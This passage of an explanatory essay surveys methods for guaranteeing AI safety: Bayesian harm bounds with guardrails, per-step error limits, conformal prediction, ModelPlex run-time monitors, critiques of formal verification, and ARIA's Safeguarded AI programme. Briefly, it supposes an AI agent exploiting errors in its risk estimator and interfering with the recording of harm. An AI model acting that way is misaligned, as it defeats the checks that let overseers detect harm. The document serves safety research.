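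w(τ̃) h(τ̃) ≥ w(τ*) h(τ*) and w(τ̃) ≤ w(τ*), so h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*).

With enough observations, the probability of harm that τ̃ predicts is therefore an upper limit on the true probability. The theorem doesn't give the number needed, so a user can't tell whether the limit is valid yet.

When an AI system learns while it acts, its observations aren't independent, because they depend on its earlier actions. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that the true theory's posterior probability is unlikely to fall far below its prior. If the prior is P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the posterior never falls below δ × P(τ*), however long the observations continue.

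The system can therefore keep a list of theories that probably always includes the true one. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the summed posteriors of that theory and all those ranked above it. The sum can't exceed 1, so if α is less than δ × P(τ*), the true theory stays on the list at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is on the list, the highest harm that any listed theory predicts is an upper limit on the harm that the true theory predicts.

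If the robot starts with ten equally plausible theories about the floor and the engineer accepts δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.005, so the robot can ignore a theory once its posterior probability is under half a per cent. With a million equally plausible theories, α must be below 0.00000005, so the robot must consider some extremely unlikely dangers.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated game. At each step, an agent chooses one of ten actions and receives a reward, and the game ends in an explosion if the reward is too high. The agent starts with up to 1,024 equally plausible theories about the rewards. A program called a guardrail blocks any action whose estimated risk of explosion is above a set threshold.

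In 10,000 games, a guardrail with α close to zero rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything, and the agent often died. The theorem gives a useful guarantee in this game only if α is below about 0.001, where the list of theories is longest. For actions with a true risk of 50 per cent, guardrails with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

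A risk that is acceptable for one action can be far too high for a long series of them. When the threshold was 10 per cent, the agent often died even if the guardrail used the true theory. A 10 per cent risk of death at each of 25 steps gives a 93 per cent chance of death during the game.

The main assumption is that the true theory is one of those under consideration. The game was set up so that this was true. Suppose that in every theory, the strength of the robot's brakes is constant, but the real brakes weaken as they heat up. The robot will settle on the theory that best fits its observations so far, and that theory may badly underestimate the danger at the end of a long shift.

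The theories "harm happened" and "the system recorded harm" make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so evidence from that period cannot favour one over the other. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories and counting any interference with the recording as harm, so that the AI system avoids even the first interference.

Several other problems remain open. Calculating the exact posterior usually takes far too much computation, so a neural network would have to approximate it, and an AI agent might learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

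### When nobody can justify a probability

A posterior requires a prior, and sometimes the engineer has no good reason to choose one over another. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for it by letting the world model give a set of probability distributions instead of one.

Suppose the engineer knows only that the chance of a worker stepping in front of the robot at any crossing is between 0.1 and 1 per cent, whatever happened at earlier crossings. Over 100 crossings, the chance that this happens at least once is between 9.5 and 63 per cent. A Bayesian who considered the two extremes equally likely would report an average of about 36 per cent. The upper limit of 63 per cent holds as long as the original range is right, but the average also depends on treating the extremes as equally likely.

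Some learning algorithms already use a set of models in this way. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes safe policy improvement, which keeps all the world models that are plausible given the data. The agent changes its behaviour only if the change is an improvement in all of them. If the true model is in the set, the new behaviour is no worse than the old, but it may still be dangerous if the old behaviour was.

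Delgrange reports that these methods work in small settings with fixed data, but need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments. Recent theorems extend the idea to neural networks, but he says they don't yet come with practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions.

### Limiting the error at each step

Instead of describing how the model might be wrong, one can limit how often it is wrong. Suppose that at each step, given that the model has been right so far, it has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. Then it is right for n steps in a row with probability at least

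(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of how a guarantee can reflect doubts about the model. If the model has at least a given probability of being accurate for n steps, and a verifier proves that the AI system is safe in the model for those steps, then the system is safe in the real world for those steps with at least that probability.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows.

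| ε | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.00001 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If the robot makes ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes. Over those steps, a model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time guarantees only a 37 per cent chance of staying safe. The real chance may be much higher, because the formula counts every error in the model as an accident, and most errors don't lead to one.

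The condition "given that the model has been right so far" matters because, if ε is only the average error rate per step, we know only that the chance of an error somewhere in n steps is at most nε. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that limit is 1, so there is no guarantee. For example, a model that is right at 99.9 per cent of steps could still make exactly one error in every run, at a random step.

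The value of ε has to come from outside the formula, for example from a test record. To guarantee 99 per cent safety over n steps, ε must be about 0.01/n. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300n steps without an error. A guarantee for one day of driving therefore requires about 300 days of driving in which the model is never wrong.

This calculation also assumes that the tested steps were independent and resembled the steps in use. They won't resemble them if the planner favours actions where the model is too optimistic, so an ε measured while people drove the robot may not apply when the planner drives it.

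The engineer can reduce ε by combining this method with a more permissive model. A model that fixes the deceleration at exactly 3 is wrong at almost every step, but one that allows anything from 2 to 4 is wrong only when the robot's deceleration falls outside that range.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI system for a short period and verifying it again before it continues. With ε = 0.001, the guarantee for ten steps is 99 per cent. Over a hundred such periods in a row, the guarantee falls back to 37 per cent, unless the new checks use fresh information, such as a measurement of the floor. Still, each new proof can start from the robot's measured position instead of a predicted one, so small errors in position don't build up.

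### Measuring the gap on recorded runs

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses the size of a model's past errors to bound its next one. The engineer records 99 drives and calculates the discrepancy of each, which is the largest distance between the robot's predicted and actual positions during the drive. She then takes the 95th smallest discrepancy, which might be 0.4 metres.

One more drive brings the total to 100. The 100 drives are exchangeable if every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. In that case, the new drive's discrepancy is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest, and therefore at most 0.4 metres. Ties can only increase this chance. If the planner keeps an extra 0.4 metres away from every shelf, the robot has at least a 95 per cent chance of avoiding them all.

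The method makes no assumption about why the model is wrong, and it works for both neural networks and handwritten models. But a strong guarantee needs many drives. With fewer than 19, the method gives no limit at the 95 per cent level. A 99.9 per cent guarantee takes at least 999 drives, so the method can't provide the tiny failure probabilities that aircraft require.

Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, applied this method to simulated robots. They sampled random planning problems, each with five round obstacles, a starting point and a goal, and compared the planner's approximate model with the "true" system on 100 of them. They then enlarged the obstacles and shrank the goal by the resulting error limit, and used an ordinary planner to solve the modified problems.

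One of the systems was a simulated drone with random disturbances, and the planner's model of it was a neural network. The drone completed about 55 per cent of its tasks without the safety margin and all of them with a margin for a 90 per cent guarantee. This comparison includes only problems for which the planner found a route with the margin, and a larger margin makes such routes harder to find.

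The safety margin changes which routes the planner chooses, so the errors on its old routes may not be typical of those on the new ones. Natraj and colleagues therefore define the discrepancy of a problem as the worst error over every route that solves it in the model. Nobody can try every route, so they used ten per problem. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover their experiments, although the observed success rates were above the guaranteed ones.

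Natraj and colleagues stress that the probability is an average over planning problems, not a guarantee for each. If 90 per cent of a warehouse robot's tasks are in open halls and 10 per cent in narrow aisles, a robot that fails in every narrow aisle can still meet a 90 per cent guarantee. The average also includes problems for which the planner finds no route. If it finds none for half of all problems, up to 20 per cent of the routes it does return could fail without violating the guarantee.

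Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail. The steps within one drive aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. Natraj and colleagues therefore compare whole trajectories, while *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) adapts the method for predictions over time. It uses the resulting error limits to work out which states a system with a learned model could reach.

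A more serious failure occurs when the recorded runs come from a simulator. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) discusses neural networks that estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from images. Only synthetic images have reliable labels, so engineers have to set the error limit using the network's errors on those. The network makes larger errors on real images, which makes the limit too small, but the limit still looks reasonable, so nothing in the output reveals the problem. Labelled real images would solve it, but nobody can get them in orbit.

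Other researchers try to bound the model's error in every state instead of on average. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates, with a stated confidence, a bound for each combination of state and action. To cover untested states, such a method has to assume a limit on how much the error can change between nearby states. Assuming that the error changes gradually is plausible for a robot's speed on a uniform floor, but not at the edge of an oil puddle.

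*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) bounds the difference between a simple model and a detailed simulator, which is used in place of the real system. The engineer still has to find out how much the simulator differs from the real system.

### Checking the model during the run

All these methods rely on an assumption made before the run. The engineer can also check during the run whether the system is still behaving as the model permits. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives a monitor for this check from a verified model.

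*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains what the method proves. Before the run, the engineer proves that if a state satisfies a condition A, every state that the model can reach from it satisfies the safety property P. During the run, the monitor takes two measured states, ω and ν, and checks whether the model can reach ν from ω. If ω satisfies A and the check succeeds, ν satisfies P.

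For the robot, let d be the distance to the shelf ahead and v the speed. In the model where the deceleration is at least 2, the robot can still stop in time whenever

d ≥ v²/4.

The engineer proves that the robot hasn't hit a shelf in any state that satisfies this condition, and that every step the model permits keeps the condition true. If the robot starts in such a state and passes every check, all its measured states have been safe.

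The monitor can check the planner's decisions before the robot carries them out. Suppose the robot is moving at 2 metres per second and the planner wants to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared for 0.1 seconds. The robot would travel 0.205 metres and reach 2.1 metres per second, and it would then need another 1.10 metres to stop. The monitor therefore allows the decision only if the shelf is at least 1.31 metres away. Otherwise a simple fallback controller brakes. The planner can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof doesn't depend on how the planner makes decisions.

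Checking the physics is harder because the monitor can do it only after the robot has acted. If the robot brakes for a tenth of a second, the model predicts that it loses at least 0.2 metres per second of speed. On an oil puddle it might lose only 0.05. The monitor reports the mismatch immediately, but the robot is already braking as hard as it can, so the fallback controller can't do any better.

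*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that the monitor detects a mismatch between the model and reality as early as possible, and that, in the model, the system could recover if the fallback took over when the mismatch began. The real fallback starts slightly later and operates in conditions that have just departed from the model.

ModelPlex therefore proves that the robot has been safe for as long as its measured behaviour has agreed with the model, not that it will never hit a shelf. In the terms of *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the monitor checks one step at a time whether the model is adequate. It relies on the sensors, so a sensor that overstates the distance to the shelf can make a dangerous step look safe. It also checks only the measured states, not what happened between them.

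Like trace validation, the check tests only whether the model is sound, but it happens while there may still be time to act.

Dalrymple and colleagues include run-time monitoring in their proposal. They point out that switching off an AI system isn't always safe, since a moving car still needs steering. The AI system therefore needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. The backup should rely on weaker assumptions about the world than the main system does, so it can still work when monitoring shows that the main model is wrong.

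Delgrange wants to go further by having the agent update its model and guarantee as it learns. In one of his examples, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there. A verifier that tracks where the model has little data would mark the route as uncertified before the robot took it. His paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't prove that such a robot would be safe.

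### Does a world model only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing tool Hypothesis, objects to the whole approach in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Developers who prove that an AI system is safe relative to a world model still have to convince him that the model matches the world. In his view, they "haven't actually solved the problem" but have moved it. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong and why, though he considers formal verification useful as part of a wider set of methods.

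Other critics point to current practice. Engineers verify parts of the software in self-driving cars and Mars landers, but nobody proves that a car won't crash or that a landing will succeed. Such proofs would be so valuable that somebody would probably have produced one by now if it were practical.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. This is right if the uncertainty covers the ways the model is actually wrong, but that is the main assumption in each of the methods above.

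They also argue that an AI system could be seriously dangerous only if it could make complicated plans that work reliably, which would require the world to be predictable enough to model. I think this reply is too quick, because an attacker needs to be right about only one route to the goal, while a safety guarantee has to cover every route. Even if an AI system can predict the world well, people may not be able to obtain a model they can audit.

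Their last reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the best of their three replies, because Hatfield-Dodds's direct analysis of threats also depends on beliefs about what could go wrong. An explicit assumption can still be false, however.

The dispute over DNA shows that the specification affects both how feasible a proof is and what it protects against. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed requiring proof that the products of DNA-making machines are safe. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't even know what all the DNA in the human body does. Defenders answer that the proof could instead show that a machine can't make certain known pathogens. That is far more realistic, because the proof concerns the machine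 and a list of sequences, not the human body. But it wouldn't protect against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose both versions. Their paper mentions machines that can't make certain pathogens, but also describes an AI system that would verify that the risk of harm from any given sequence is below a limit. The criticism applies mainly to this broader version. Better knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough to overcome it because, as they acknowledge, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics alone.

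Defenders also point out that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, instead of trying to verify existing ones. They add that a guarantee can be valuable even if the model isn't completely accurate, and give cryptography as an example. People rely every day on cryptographers' proofs that an attacker with certain abilities can't break a code. The Spectre attacks show the limits of this comparison, because an attacker who can measure time may get the secret without breaking the code.

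The critics' objection isn't decisive for the warehouse robot, because an engineer can measure the brakes on many floors, build in a margin and monitor the result. The objection is much stronger against a guarantee that a chatbot's advice will never hurt anyone, because the world model would have to predict what people do with the advice.

### A research programme changes direction

The British government's research agency ARIA has funded work on guaranteed safe AI since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

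In May 2026 the programme published a new plan, for which Ammann gives two reasons in *Safeguarded AI*. AI had progressed faster than the programme expected, so it redirected £18 million it had set aside for adapting AI models into tools for modelling and verification. An international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

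The tools are meant to let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs while a small group of people directs and audits them. Ammann expects that as AI takes over proof search, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. People therefore need help finding hidden assumptions and unusual cases. One planned tool would check at run time whether new observations agree with the model of the environment, and alert people to differences that could affect safety.

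The programme will first apply the tools to cybersecurity, where the systems are mostly software and the world model can be smaller. Later applications may include energy networks, transport and medical devices. Some of these would combine a main controller with a run-time monitor and a backup controller, and the guarantee would cover all three together. For scientific models, such as those of the climate or economy, Ammann suggests the aim may have to change from correctness to consistency. This is close to Smith's 1985 complaint that proofs about programs establish only "relative consistency".

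The plan also discusses a problem critics have raised about proofs that pass from one organisation to another. A regulator can check a proof with a small, trusted program, but this doesn't show that the proof describes the machine in front of her, which might contain a different chip or a later version of the software. Ammann lists this among the programme's unsolved problems, along with how to produce a proof that others can check without revealing confidential details of the system.
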